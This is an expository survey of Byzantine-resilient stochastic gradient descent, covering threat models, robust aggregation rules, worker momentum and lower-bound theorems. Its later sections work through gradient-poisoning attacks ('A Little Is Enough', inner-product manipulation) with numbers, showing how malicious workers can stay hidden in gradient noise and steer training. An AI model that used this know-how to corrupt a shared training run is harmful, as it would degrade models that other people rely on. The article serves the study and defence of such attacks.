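# Worker Momentum in Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent

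## What is Byzantine-resilient stochastic gradient descent?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training machine-learning models. At each step, it uses a small random sample of the training data to estimate the direction that lowers the model's error fastest, then moves the model's parameters slightly in that direction. For large models or datasets, engineers split this work across many machines, some of which may return wrong results. Byzantine-resilient SGD refers to variants of SGD that still train an accurate model when a minority of the machines send arbitrary messages. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. In machine learning, it covers accidental faults as well as deliberate attacks. Guerraoui, Gupta and Pinot (2023), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, include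 both machines with corrupt data and machines that misbehave arbitrarily. These methods commonly use worker momentum, in which each machine sends a running average of its recent results instead of the latest one.

### One round of training

The usual setup has one server and n workers. The server holds the parameters x, a long vector of numbers, and the loss F(x) measures how badly a model with those parameters performs on average over the data. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) describes the ordinary version of a round t as follows.

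1. The server sends the current parameters x_(t-1) to every worker.
2. Each worker i draws a mini-batch, a small random set of training examples, and computes the gradient of the loss on it. This vector, g_t^i, estimates the true gradient ∇F(x_(t-1)), which points in the direction of steepest increase of the loss.
3. Each worker sends its estimate to the server.
4. The server averages the n estimates and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

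x_t = x_(t-1) − η · (1/n) · (g_t^1 + … + g_t^n)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step, and the procedure repeats for T rounds.

Step 4 is the weak point. If a model has a single parameter and three workers send the gradients 2, 3 and 4, the average is 3, and with η = 0.1 the parameter falls by 0.3. If the third worker sends −305 instead of 4, the average becomes −100, and the parameter rises by 10, in the wrong direction and more than thirty times as far. In general, a worker that knows what the other n − 1 workers sent can make the average equal any target U by sending nU minus the sum of their messages. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the same for every weighted sum with non-zero weights, so adjusting the weights in advance does not help. Extreme values are easy to notice, but Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust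 Distributed Learning*, point out that a few Byzantine machines can also do significant damage with moderate values, which are much harder to spot.

### Where wrong messages come from

Some wrong gradients come from broken hardware in a well-run datacentre. In silent data corruption, a chip computes a wrong number and raises no error. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite Meta's count of six unplanned interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while it trained Gemini. They then took fifteen machines that had failed production tests and ran them alongside healthy ones. In a single step, the faulty machines' gradients differed from the correct gradient by at most about 5% of its length, which is mild by the standards of this field, though on some machines the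 loss spiked during fine-tuning. The size of an error is also a poor guide to the harm it does. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some large errors fade as training goes on, while other errors bias later updates and do lasting damage.

The more familiar setting is federated learning, in which phones, hospitals or other data owners train a shared model through a central server and keep their data to themselves. The server's operator controls none of the devices. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, list cheap hardware, corrupted data and adversaries among the causes of bad updates.

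In open training over the internet, the operator may not even know who the participants are. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens with whoever chose to join. A validator scored contributions by how much they lowered the loss on small batches of data, and the system rescaled the selected ones relative to their median length so that no single participant could dominate the average. *Agora* (2026) describes a similar project on consumer graphics cards whose owners come and go without warning. Scoring like that in *Covenant-72B* requires trustworthy data on the server, which the methods below don't need.

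### The threat model

Proofs in this field assume a nearly worst-case opponent. Up to f of the n workers are Byzantine, a fraction δ = f/n, and the server does not know which ones. They may send any vector. Blanchard and colleagues also let them cooperate and know both the server's aggregation rule and the vectors that the honest workers propose. A real attacker would seldom see every honest message before sending its own, but a guarantee against the assumed opponent also holds against every weaker one, including a faulty chip.

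The server is honest and reliable. *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2020) specifies that the attackers can only submit messages to the server and cannot overwrite the parameters it holds. In Blanchard's version, they also cannot stall a round by staying silent, because the server replaces a missing message with a vector of zeros.

The set of Byzantine workers also stays the same throughout training. This assumption matters a good deal for momentum, which relies on a worker's past gradients. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) notes that if a different group could turn Byzantine in every round, no algorithm could converge to the optimum. The paper suggests registering participants in advance so an attacker cannot come back under a new name.

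Finally, f must be smaller than n/2. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) proves this for deterministic algorithms using a case with two workers, one of them Byzantine. Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed to end within a distance ε = 4 of the honest worker's best parameter value. The honest worker's loss has its minimum at 0, and the Byzantine worker behaves exactly like an honest worker whose loss has the same shape but its minimum at 10. The server can't tell which worker is honest. If the first is, the answer must lie between −4 and 4; if the second is, it must lie between 6 and 14. A deterministic algorithm gives the same answer in both cases because the server's input is the same, but no answer lies in both ranges. The same argument applies with more workers, because a Byzantine group at least as large as the honest one can imitate honest workers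 whose losses have a different minimum. When f is below n/2, the honest workers are in the majority, and Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that resilience is then achievable.

### Five robust aggregators

The standard defence changes only step 4, replacing the average with a robust aggregator, a rule that limits how far a minority of messages can move the result. Five such rules recur in the literature on momentum.

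The coordinate-wise median returns, for each model parameter, the median of the n values that the workers sent. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Yin and colleagues analysed both. Because both rules treat each parameter separately, they can return a vector that no worker sent.

The geometric median is the vector v that minimises the sum of distances ‖v − m_1‖ + … + ‖v − m_n‖, where m_i is the message from worker i. With a single parameter, it coincides with the ordinary median. The average minimises the sum of squared distances instead, which gives distant messages much more influence. Neither kind of median requires the server to know f.

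Krum, introduced by Blanchard and colleagues, scores each message by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and outputs the message with the lowest score. It leaves out the more distant messages because Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluders can defeat a simpler rule that sums the squared distances to all the others. One colluder sends a vector far away, which shifts the mean of all the messages, and the other sends exactly that mean, which the rule then selects. The proof of Krum's resilience requires 2f + 2 < n, slightly more than an honest majority. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring messages.

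Centered clipping, from Karimireddy and colleagues, starts at a reference point v, normally the previous round's output. It measures each message's displacement from v, shortens any displacement longer than a radius τ to length τ, and adds the average of the results to v:

v_new = v + (1/n) · Σ (m_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖m_i − v‖)

The rule can repeat this step, though one pass is often enough in practice. One message can shift the result by at most τ/n per pass. However, somebody has to choose τ, and Farhadkhani and colleagues object that choosing it well requires knowing the size of the gradient noise beforehand.

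Pinot and Gupta (2023), in *Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning*, illustrate the first two rules with five workers that send 3, 1, 3, 6 and 8, where one worker may be Byzantine. The table adds the other rules and a second case in which the 8 becomes 800. Krum uses the two nearest neighbours because n − f − 2 = 2. Centered clipping makes one pass, starting from v = 3 with τ = 2.

| Rule | Messages 1, 3, 3, 6, 8 | Messages 1, 3, 3, 6, 800 |
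| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 4.2 | 162.6 |
| Median (also the geometric median) | 3 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | 4 | 4 |
| Krum | 3 | 3 |
| Centered clipping | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The trimmed mean drops the 1 and the largest value and averages 3, 3 and 6. For Krum, each 3 is at distance 0 from the other 3 and distance 2 from the 1, so its score is 0² + 2² = 4. The 1 scores 8, and the 6 scores 13 in the first list and 18 in the second. In centered clipping, the displacements from 3 are −2, 0, 0, 3 and 5. Clipping shrinks the last two to 2, so the average displacement is 0.4.

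Changing the 8 to 800 does not affect the output of any of the robust rules, but none of them recovers the honest average either. If the fifth worker is Byzantine, the honest messages average 3.25, and every rule's output is slightly off. If the Byzantine worker is instead the one that sent 1, the honest average in the first list is 5, and the median is off by 2. The server cannot tell these cases apart. The size of this aggregation error depends on how far apart the honest messages are, which is why momentum can help.

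### What the training is supposed to reach

Honest messages differ even when all honest workers draw from the same data, because each one computes its gradient on a different random mini-batch. The standard assumption is that an honest gradient is correct on average and that its expected squared distance from the true gradient is bounded:

E‖g_t^i − ∇F(x_(t-1))‖² ≤ σ²

Here E denotes the average over the random draws, and σ² is the gradient noise. Noise at different honest workers is independent. A worker can lower σ² by using a larger mini-batch, and b times as many examples divide it by b, but the worker then has to compute b times as many gradients in every round. (Honest workers with different data disagree for a further reason, which calls for separate treatment.)

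The loss must also be smooth, which means that its gradient cannot change abruptly. A constant L limits the change:

‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y

For example, the loss F(x) = x² has gradient 2x, so L = 2. Analyses of SGD need an assumption of this kind because, without one, a gradient measured at one point gives no information about the loss a short step away. Momentum depends on the assumption more heavily because it reuses gradients computed at the server's earlier parameters.

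Ideally, training would find the parameters with the lowest possible loss. But the loss of a neural network is non-convex and can have many local minima, and finding the lowest point of a non-convex function is NP-hard in general, as Allouah, Gupta and colleagues note in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). Theorists therefore settle for a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. This may be a local minimum, but it may also be a saddle point, from which the loss still decreases in some directions. The formal goal is an output x̂ with E‖∇F(x̂)‖² ≤ ε for a small ε, despite up to f Byzantine workers. Theorems usually bound the average of the squared gradient length over all T rounds. Farhadkhani and colleagues connect the two by having the server output the parameters from a randomly chosen round, whose expected squared gradient length equals that average.

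### Momentum in two conventions

Momentum replaces the newest gradient with a weighted combination of all gradients so far, in which older ones count for less. Papers write it in two ways. In the running average, used by Karimireddy and colleagues and by Farhadkhani and colleagues, the weights on past and present add up to one:

m_t = β · m_(t-1) + (1 − β) · g_t, with m_0 = 0

The momentum coefficient β lies between 0 and 1, and β = 0 gives back plain SGD. The raw sum, used by El-Mhamdi and colleagues and by much standard software, gives the new gradient its full weight:

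u_t = β · u_(t-1) + g_t, with u_0 = 0

With β = 0.9 and gradients 2, 4 and 3, the raw sum u_t takes the values 2, 5.8 and 8.22, and the running average m_t takes the values 0.2, 0.58 and 0.822, each one tenth as large. In general, the running average is (1 − β) times the raw sum, because if m_(t-1) = (1 − β) · u_(t-1), then m_t = β(1 − β) · u_(t-1) + (1 − β) · g_t = (1 − β) · u_t. For a fixed β, a raw sum with learning rate η takes the same steps as a running average with learning rate η/(1 − β).

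The equivalence still holds under robust aggregation as long as scaling all messages by a constant scales the output by the same constant. Medians, trimmed means and Krum have this property. Centered clipping has it only if its radius τ is scaled too, so Karimireddy and colleagues multiply τ by 1 − β when they use the running average.

The choice of convention is harmless in a proof but can mislead when comparing experiments. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 in the raw-sum form, with the learning rate unchanged, is equivalent to raising β by the same amount in the running-average form and also making the learning rate ten times larger. A smaller problem is that the running average starts from zero, so in the example it is only 0.822 after three gradients of about 3. Some versions avoid this by setting the first momentum equal to the first gradient.

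Where the averaging takes place matters more than the formula used for it. With server momentum, the workers send raw gradients, and the server aggregates them and keeps a running average of the results. With worker momentum, each worker sends a running average of its own gradients, and the server aggregates these averages. Ruan, Wang and Liu analyse worker momentum in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026). *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) keeps the same exchange of messages and changes only what the server does afterwards.

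Under plain averaging the two arrangements are identical, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues observe, because the order of averaging over workers and over time doesn't matter. With a robust aggregator such as the median, the order does matter. Suppose three workers send 1, 2 and 9 in one round and 9, 2 and 4 in the next, and give both rounds equal weight for simplicity. The averages of the two rounds are 4 and 5, which add up to 9, and the workers' totals of 10, 4 and 13 also average 9. The medians of the two rounds are 2 and 4, which add up to 6, while the median of the workers' totals is 10.

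## Why does disagreement among honest workers limit every robust aggregator?

A robust aggregator can neutralise a message that lies far from all the others, but not a wrong message that an honest worker could plausibly have sent. The more the honest messages differ, the more wrong messages can pass as honest.

### What attackers can do to a median

When honest workers are in the majority, the median of a single parameter always lies between the smallest and largest honest values, a fact Farhadkhani and colleagues use in their proofs. If the median were below every honest value, more than half of all the values would be above it, which contradicts the definition of a median. An attacker who sends minus one million therefore gains nothing over one who sends a number just below the lowest honest value. Both can only move the median within the honest range, so the damage depends on how wide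 that range is.

Suppose there are 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. The true gradient is 1, and each honest gradient has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 4. The median of 25 messages is the 13th smallest. If the five attackers send very low values, they occupy the five lowest places, and the 13th smallest message overall is the 8th smallest of the 20 honest ones. On average, the 8th smallest of 20 normal draws lies 0.315 standard deviations below the mean, so the server's output averages

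1 − 0.315 × 4 ≈ −0.26

The output has the wrong sign, so a step based on it raises the loss. The output also varies from round to round because the honest draws vary. It is negative in about 59% of rounds, whereas the plain average of the 20 honest gradients would be negative in about 13%.

If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 4, the same attack would lower the output only to 0.87 and barely slow training. The average output changes sign when the standard deviation reaches about 3.2 times the true gradient.

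The trimmed mean does worse than the median here. It drops the five lowest messages, which are all Byzantine, and the five highest, which are all honest. That leaves the 15 lowest honest values, which average about −0.62.

The attackers don't need extreme values either. Five messages of −3 have the same effect on the median in about 99% of rounds. An honest worker sends −3 or less about one time in six, so the server has no good reason to reject such messages, and the attackers can send them every round.

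### Three definitions of robustness

To compare aggregators, theorists bound the aggregation error, the distance between an aggregator's output and the average m̄ of the honest messages. The bound is always a multiple of the disagreement among the honest workers, but theorists have used three different measures of that disagreement.

Karimireddy and colleagues use the expected distance between two workers. They treat the honest messages as independent random vectors and assume that E‖m_i − m_j‖² ≤ ρ² for any fixed pair of honest workers i and j. If every honest message has variance σ² around the same mean, then ρ² = 2σ². A rule is a (δ_max, c)-robust aggregator if, for every Byzantine fraction δ up to δ_max,

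E‖output − m̄‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²

The breakdown point δ_max is the largest fraction of Byzantine workers that the guarantee covers, and c measures the quality of the output. The bound is zero when there are no Byzantine workers or when all honest messages agree, so in both cases the rule must return the honest average exactly.

Centered clipping meets this definition with δ_max = 0.1 and c = 4000, if it starts close enough to the honest average or makes enough passes. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise these constants. The limit on δ comes from their proof, in which each pass multiplies the starting point's squared error by 9.7δ. This factor is below one only when δ < 1/9.7, so the guarantee does not cover five attackers among 25 workers (δ = 0.2).

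Farhadkhani and colleagues use the diameter, the largest distance between any two honest messages. Their definition involves no probabilities. A rule is (f, λ)-resilient if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖output − m̄_S‖ ≤ λ · (largest ‖m_i − m_j‖ for i and j in S)

where m̄_S is the average over the group. The inequality has to hold for every possible group because the server doesn't know which group is the honest one.

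Allouah and colleagues keep this structure but replace the diameter with the honest spread. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f,

‖output − m̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖m_i − m̄_S‖², summed over i in S

The diameter gives looser results because it depends on only two messages. Take 20 honest workers, of whom 19 send 0 and one sends 1. The diameter is 1 and the spread is 0.0475, so the squared diameter is about 21 times the spread. If ten send 0 and ten send 1, the diameter is still 1, but the spread is 0.25, so the squared diameter is only 4 times the spread. A bound based on the diameter is the same in both cases, although the honest workers disagree much more in the second.

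The difference between spread and diameter matters when a proof has to use the gradient noise σ², which limits the spread but not the diameter. Farhadkhani and colleagues therefore bound the squared diameter by four times the sum of the honest messages' squared distances from their average. That sum is n − f times the spread, so their bound on the squared aggregation error includes a factor that grows with the number of workers.

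A guarantee in terms of κ implies both of the others. Allouah and colleagues show that an (f, κ)-robust rule is also (f, λ)-resilient with λ = √(κ/2), and that it meets Karimireddy and colleagues' definition with c = κn/(2f). *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) gives a slightly sharper conversion, cδ = (κ/2)(1 − 1/(n − f)), when ρ² bounds the average squared distance over pairs of different workers. With 20 honest workers, this value of cδ is 5% smaller.

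### How the rules compare

The table lists the coefficients that Farhadkhani and colleagues (λ) and Allouah and colleagues (κ) proved for four of the rules, with their values for 25 workers, five of them attackers. Smaller coefficients are better. Δ is the smaller of 2√(n − f) and √d, where d is the number of model parameters, and the values assume at least 80 parameters. Krum here means a slight variant that tolerates any f below n/2.

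| Rule | λ | λ for n = 25, f = 5 | κ | κ for n = 25, f = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trimmed mean | Δ · f/(n − f) | 2.2 | 6 · f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 2.7 |
| Krum | 1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f)) | 2.2 | 6 · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 8.0 |
| Geometric median | 1 + (n − f)/√(n(n − 2f)) | 2.0 | 4 · (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 7.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Δ · n/(2(n − f)) | 5.6 | 4 · (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 7.1 |
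| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n − f) | 0.25 | f/(n − 2f) | 0.33 |

The table omits centered clipping, for which Farhadkhani and colleagues could not establish a λ.

λ multiplies a distance and κ a squared distance, so comparing them requires converting one to the other's scale. After conversion, the newer analysis is better for all four rules. The coordinate-wise median improves the most, as its κ of 7.1 implies a λ of 1.9 instead of 5.6. The older coefficient for this rule also grows with the number of workers or parameters, while κ does not if the Byzantine fraction is bounded away from one half.

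The κ column also shows a difference between rules that average many messages and rules that pick a central one. As f/n goes to zero, κ goes to zero for the trimmed mean but stays above 4 for both medians and above 6 for Krum. Better proofs could lower those constants, though not to zero. Suppose 12 honest workers send −1, 12 send +1, and a single attacker sends +1. The honest average is 0 and the spread is 1. The attacker gives +1 a majority, so the median and Krum both output 1, and κ must be at least 1 for these rules even with one attacker in 25. The trimmed mean drops one message from each end and returns 1/23, or about 0.04.

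This explains why Karimireddy and colleagues wrote that most existing rules fail their definition, which requires a fixed c as δ shrinks. With one attacker among 25 workers, the conversion gives c ≈ 3.4 for the trimmed mean but c ≈ 54 for the median, and the median's value keeps rising as workers join. (Mixing each message with its nearest neighbours before aggregation repairs this weakness.)

None of these values of κ is known to be the smallest possible. In *Byzantine Machine Learning: MultiKrum and an Optimal Notion of Robustness*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) define κ* as the smallest κ that is valid for a given rule and prove upper and lower bounds on it. For 25 workers and five attackers, their formulas put κ* between 1.5 and 7.8 for Krum, and between 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum when it averages the n − f lowest-scoring messages. They also give the first proof that κ is finite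 for Multi-Krum, which practitioners already preferred because it did better in experiments. The exact values for the trimmed mean and the two medians are still unknown, so the ranking in the table partly reflects how tight the proven bounds are.

### Why no rule can avoid the error

A cleverer aggregator cannot remove the problem, because different groups of honest workers can be behind the same set of messages. Suppose the server receives −1 from 20 workers and 7 from the other five, and knows that five of the 25 are Byzantine. There are at least two explanations:

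- The 20 workers that sent −1 are honest. The honest average is −1, and the spread is zero.
- Five of the workers that sent −1 are Byzantine. The honest workers are the other 15 and the five that sent 7, so the honest average is (15 × (−1) + 5 × 7)/20 = 1, and the spread is 12.

Any rule with a finite κ must return −1, because under the first explanation the 20 honest workers agree perfectly and no error is allowed. If the second explanation is true, the output is off by 2 and has the wrong sign. The squared error is 4, a third of the spread. This ratio is the limit f/(n − 2f) in the table, which Allouah and colleagues prove for all n and f with the same construction. Returning a compromise such as 0 would reduce the error in the second case, but the rule would then fail in the first.

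Karimireddy and colleagues prove a version in which the honest messages are random. Each message equals ρ/√δ with probability δ/2 and 0 otherwise, so the mean is ρ√δ/2. With probability at least one half, no more than δn of the messages are non-zero. Byzantine workers can then create the same picture when every honest worker's message is 0. The two possible means differ by ρ√δ/2, and since the server cannot tell which is right, a squared error of order δρ² is unavoidable. (The theorem gives the constant as 1, but the squared gap in the proof is δρ²/4.)

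This limit does not depend on n, so adding workers doesn't help if the Byzantine fraction stays the same. In the median example, the median of 2,500 workers with 500 attackers would average about −0.27, almost the same as before. The honest average would be far more accurate, with a standard deviation of only 0.09. But the attacked median would also fluctuate less, so it would be negative, which is the wrong direction, in about 99% of rounds instead of 59%.

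These limits apply to the worst possible set of honest messages, and the error under ordinary noise can be smaller. In the median example with 25 workers, the squared shift is about 0.1σ², well below a third of the spread. That shift still reversed the sign because the noise was large compared with the gradient.

A server rarely knows f exactly and may prepare for a larger number, f̂, which raises the lower limit on κ. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that κ must then be at least f̂/(n − f − f̂). If five of 25 workers are Byzantine, the lower limit is 0.33 when the server prepares for five and 1 when it prepares for ten.

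### Errors without an attacker

The same formula gives a positive limit when f is zero. If all 25 workers in the −1 and 7 example are honest, their average is 0.6, but a rule that guards against five attackers still has to ignore the five workers that sent 7 and return −1, because those five could be attackers.

Karimireddy and colleagues found that median-like rules can keep making this kind of mistake. In one of their examples, noise makes each worker send −1 or +1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum always return −1 or +1 for any odd number of workers, however large.

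Skewed noise, in which one tail is longer than the other, causes a steadier error. For example, the distribution with density 3/x⁴ for x of at least 1 has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75, but its median is the cube root of 2, about 1.26. Adding workers moves the sample median toward 1.26 rather than the mean. The paper uses such cases to prove that on some simple convex problems, ordinary SGD reaches the optimum while the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum do not, even when every worker is honest.

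They also demonstrated the effect on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They made each class of digit half as common as the one before, shuffled the data and divided it among 16 honest workers, each of which used one image per round. Gradients from images of the same digit are similar, so most of the messages clustered around the one or two most common digits. The two medians and Krum followed these clusters and reached about 75% accuracy, which is the share of the two most common digits in the data. Centered clipping and the trimmed mean, which let rarer gradients contribute, were not limited to this accuracy.

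The practical risk depends on the task. Karimireddy and colleagues consider median-like rules adequate for standard image recognition with large mini-batches, where the noise is close to normally distributed. They advise caution with these rules for small mini-batches, imbalanced datasets and language tasks, where a few unusual examples can contribute much of the useful gradient.

### When does the output still point the right way?

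Earlier proofs did not measure the aggregation error. They asked whether the output has, on average, a positive inner product with the true gradient, in which case a small enough step lowers the loss. This depends on the variance-norm ratio, the variance of an honest message divided by the squared length of its mean. El-Mhamdi and colleagues list the conditions under which the proofs for two of the rules work. The coordinate-wise median requires

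variance-norm ratio < 1/(n − f)

and Krum requires

variance-norm ratio < 1/(2K), where K = n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)]/(n − 2f − 2)

For 25 workers and five attackers, the limit for the median is 1/20. For Krum, K = 20 + (90 + 475)/13 ≈ 63.5, so the limit is about 1/127. The standard deviation of the noise in one honest gradient must therefore be below 22% of the gradient's length for the median, and below 9% for Krum.

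The median example far exceeds these limits, since its variance is 16 and its gradient is 1, giving a ratio of 16. To meet the conditions, each worker would need mini-batches 320 times as large for the median and about 2,030 times as large for Krum. No fixed mini-batch size would be enough for a whole training run unless the noise vanished along with the gradient, because the ratio grows without limit as the gradient approaches zero near a stationary point.

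The conditions are sufficient but far from necessary. In the example, the median's average output keeps the right sign until the ratio reaches about 10, which is 200 times the limit in the proof. The newer coefficients narrow this gap. An output has a positive inner product with the honest average whenever the aggregation error is shorter than that average. An (f, κ)-robust rule guarantees an error this small if the spread is less than 1/κ times the average's squared length. With the values in the table, 1/κ is about 1/7 for the median and 1/8 for Krum. Real gradients are often much noisier than any of these limits allow, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that the older conditions almost never held during training.

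## How do attacks hidden in gradient noise add up over many rounds?

An attacker who shifts the server's output by a fraction of a standard deviation does little harm in one round. But training takes thousands of rounds, and shifts in a constant direction add up faster than noise from honest workers. The noise changes direction randomly, so its sum over t rounds grows in proportion to √t, while the sum of the shifts grows in proportion to t. In the example with 25 workers, the five attackers lower the median by 1.26 per round on average, while the output's random variation has a standard deviation of about 1.1. After 100 rounds, the shifts add up to 126, and the summed random variation has a standard deviation of about 11.

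Karimireddy and colleagues call such attacks time-coupled. Two of them, both from 2019, recur throughout the literature on momentum. El-Mhamdi and colleagues write both in the same form, with every Byzantine worker sending the honest average ḡ plus a multiple of some attack direction.

### "A Little Is Enough"

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, shift every parameter's value by a small multiple z of the honest standard deviation. For parameter j, each Byzantine worker sends

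ḡ_j − z · σ_j

where σ_j is the standard deviation of the honest values for that parameter. (Their workers return updated parameters instead of gradients, so they add z · σ_j. The effect is the same because a training step goes against the gradient.) Since σ_j is never negative, the shift has the same sign in every round, whichever way the true gradient points.

The attacker picks the largest z that still lets the Byzantine value become the median. With 50 workers, 24 of them Byzantine, a majority is 26, so two honest workers must lie further out than the attackers. Baruch and colleagues use the z that a normal variable exceeds with probability 2/50, which is 1.75. This is slightly too large, because on average only one of the 26 honest workers lies beyond it. Karimireddy and colleagues divide by the number of honest workers instead, which gives z ≈ 1.4. The attack still works if z is too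 large, because the median then falls on or near an honest value just short of the attackers' value.

In the example with 25 workers, the five attackers need eight of the 20 honest workers below them, so z is only 0.25. Each attacker sends 1 − 0.25 × 4, or roughly 0. This lowers the median's average output by 0.175 standard deviations, from 1 to about 0.3.

Such a message does not look unusual within a single round. At z = 1, it is as far from the honest average as a typical honest message, and at smaller z it is closer. Krum may select it over the honest messages. If the noise is independent across many parameters, two honest messages are typically a squared distance of 2σ² apart. At z = 1, an honest message and a Byzantine one are also 2σ² apart, but the Byzantine messages are identical. With 25 workers and five attackers, Krum adds up each message's 18 smallest squared distances to the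 others and selects the message with the lowest total. An honest message scores about 36σ² and a Byzantine one about 28σ², so Krum selects a Byzantine message. Baruch and colleagues point out that a single malicious message can be enough against Krum, because Krum outputs only one message.

In Baruch and colleagues' experiments, this attack reduced accuracy less with plain averaging than with the robust rules. If 24% of workers shift their messages by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.36 standard deviations.

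The attacker also needs less information than the usual threat model allows. When all workers draw from the same data, the corrupted workers can estimate ḡ_j and σ_j from honest gradients they compute themselves, without seeing the other workers' messages.

### Inner-product manipulation

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, start from a gap in guarantees that only limit the aggregation error. Near a stationary point, the true gradient is so short that an output can be close to it and still have a negative inner product with it. In their attack, every Byzantine worker sends

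−γ · ḡ

for some positive γ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' version is (1 − s) · ḡ, which also covers shrunken copies of the average (s between 0 and 1) and matches Xie and colleagues' formula when s = 1 + γ.

The best attack strength γ depends on the aggregator. Against the median, a large γ works because it puts all the attackers' values on one side of the honest values. If three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, although the honest average is 0.1. Against Krum, a large γ fails because it isolates the attackers, but a small one succeeds. Xie and colleagues give an example with six honest gradients, 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers at −0.1. Each attacker has two identical neighbours and two honest ones close by, so it gets the lowest score, and Krum outputs −0.1. Blanchard's earlier experiments used a reversed gradient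 scaled to a large length, which Krum rejects easily.

Xie and colleagues also found that training stalled under median aggregation when 12 of 25 workers sent zeros. With 12 zeros among 25 values, the median is zero unless all 13 honest values have the same sign. When a gradient is tiny compared with its noise, all 13 signs match about once in 4,000 rounds for any one parameter.

Inner-product manipulation is also hard to detect when gradients are noisy. With γ = 0.1, the attackers in the 25-worker example send −0.1, which is only 0.275 standard deviations below the true gradient, and they cut the median's average output to about 0.25. The attack gets easier to carry out and less visible as ḡ shrinks during training. Later experiments often use similarly mild settings. For example, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) sets z = 1 for the first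 attack and γ = 0.1 for the second.

### Why longer training does not help

Suppose the loss is F(x) = μx²/2, which has gradient μx and its minimum at 0. Under the attack with z = 0.25, the median's output averages μx − 0.175σ instead of μx. That is zero at x = 0.175σ/μ, so training settles around this point and not around 0. The loss there exceeds the minimum by

(0.175σ)²/(2μ) ≈ 0.015 · σ²/μ

A smaller learning rate reduces the random movement around this point but does not move the point. With a flatter loss (smaller μ), the same shift pushes the parameter further before the gradient grows large enough to balance it.

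Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a very large class of algorithms has an error floor of this form, though a different aggregator might still do better than the median.

### The theorem on permutation-invariant algorithms

An algorithm is permutation-invariant if shuffling the workers' gradients within each round doesn't change its output, even with a different shuffle in every round. The median, trimmed mean, Krum and geometric median are all permutation-invariant. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, so is every method that uses only the current round, because a worker's number carries no information until the server links it to that worker's earlier messages.

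The class also includes some methods that remember earlier rounds but keep no record of what each worker sent. Server momentum is one, because shuffling the workers before aggregation does not change any of the outputs it averages. Centered clipping, which starts from the previous round's result, is another.

The theorem concerns μ-strongly convex losses, which curve upward at least as much as the parabola μx²/2 in every direction. These are among the easiest problems in optimisation. For any permutation-invariant algorithm, any Byzantine fraction δ and any number of rounds T with

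δn ≥ 4(1 + ln T)

there is a μ-strongly convex problem on which the algorithm's final output x̂ satisfies

E[F(x̂)] − min F ≥ constant · δσ²/μ

The proof extends the imitation argument behind the single-round limit to a whole training run. It uses two problems that produce the same messages but have different solutions. Let p = δ/6.

1. In the first problem, every worker is honest. The loss is μx²/2 − σ√p · x, with its minimum at x = σ√p/μ. A worker's stochastic gradient is μx − σ/√p with probability p, and μx otherwise. Its average is the true gradient, and its variance is at most σ².
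2. In the second problem, the loss is μx²/2, with its minimum at 0. Honest workers have no noise and always send μx. In each round, the Byzantine workers draw a random number from the distribution of the count of unusual gradients in the first problem, and that many of them send μx − σ/√p.

The imitation works as long as the required number of unusual messages never exceeds δn, the number of Byzantine workers. The required number averages δn/6, and the condition on n makes the chance of exceeding δn in any one round at most 1/(2T). The Byzantine workers can therefore keep up the imitation for all T rounds with probability at least one half. When they do, the server receives the same collection of messages in both problems, so a permutation-invariant algorithm must give the same answer to both. No answer is close to both minima, so the expected error must be at least δσ²/(96μ) in one of the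 two problems.

Suppose there are 240 workers, 48 of them Byzantine in the second problem, and training runs for 10,000 rounds. In both problems, about eight workers send the unusual gradient each round. Every worker sends it about 333 times in the first problem, whereas in the second each Byzantine worker sends it about 1,667 times and the honest workers never do. Counting how often each worker sends it would distinguish the two problems within a few dozen rounds, but a permutation-invariant algorithm cannot keep a count for each worker.

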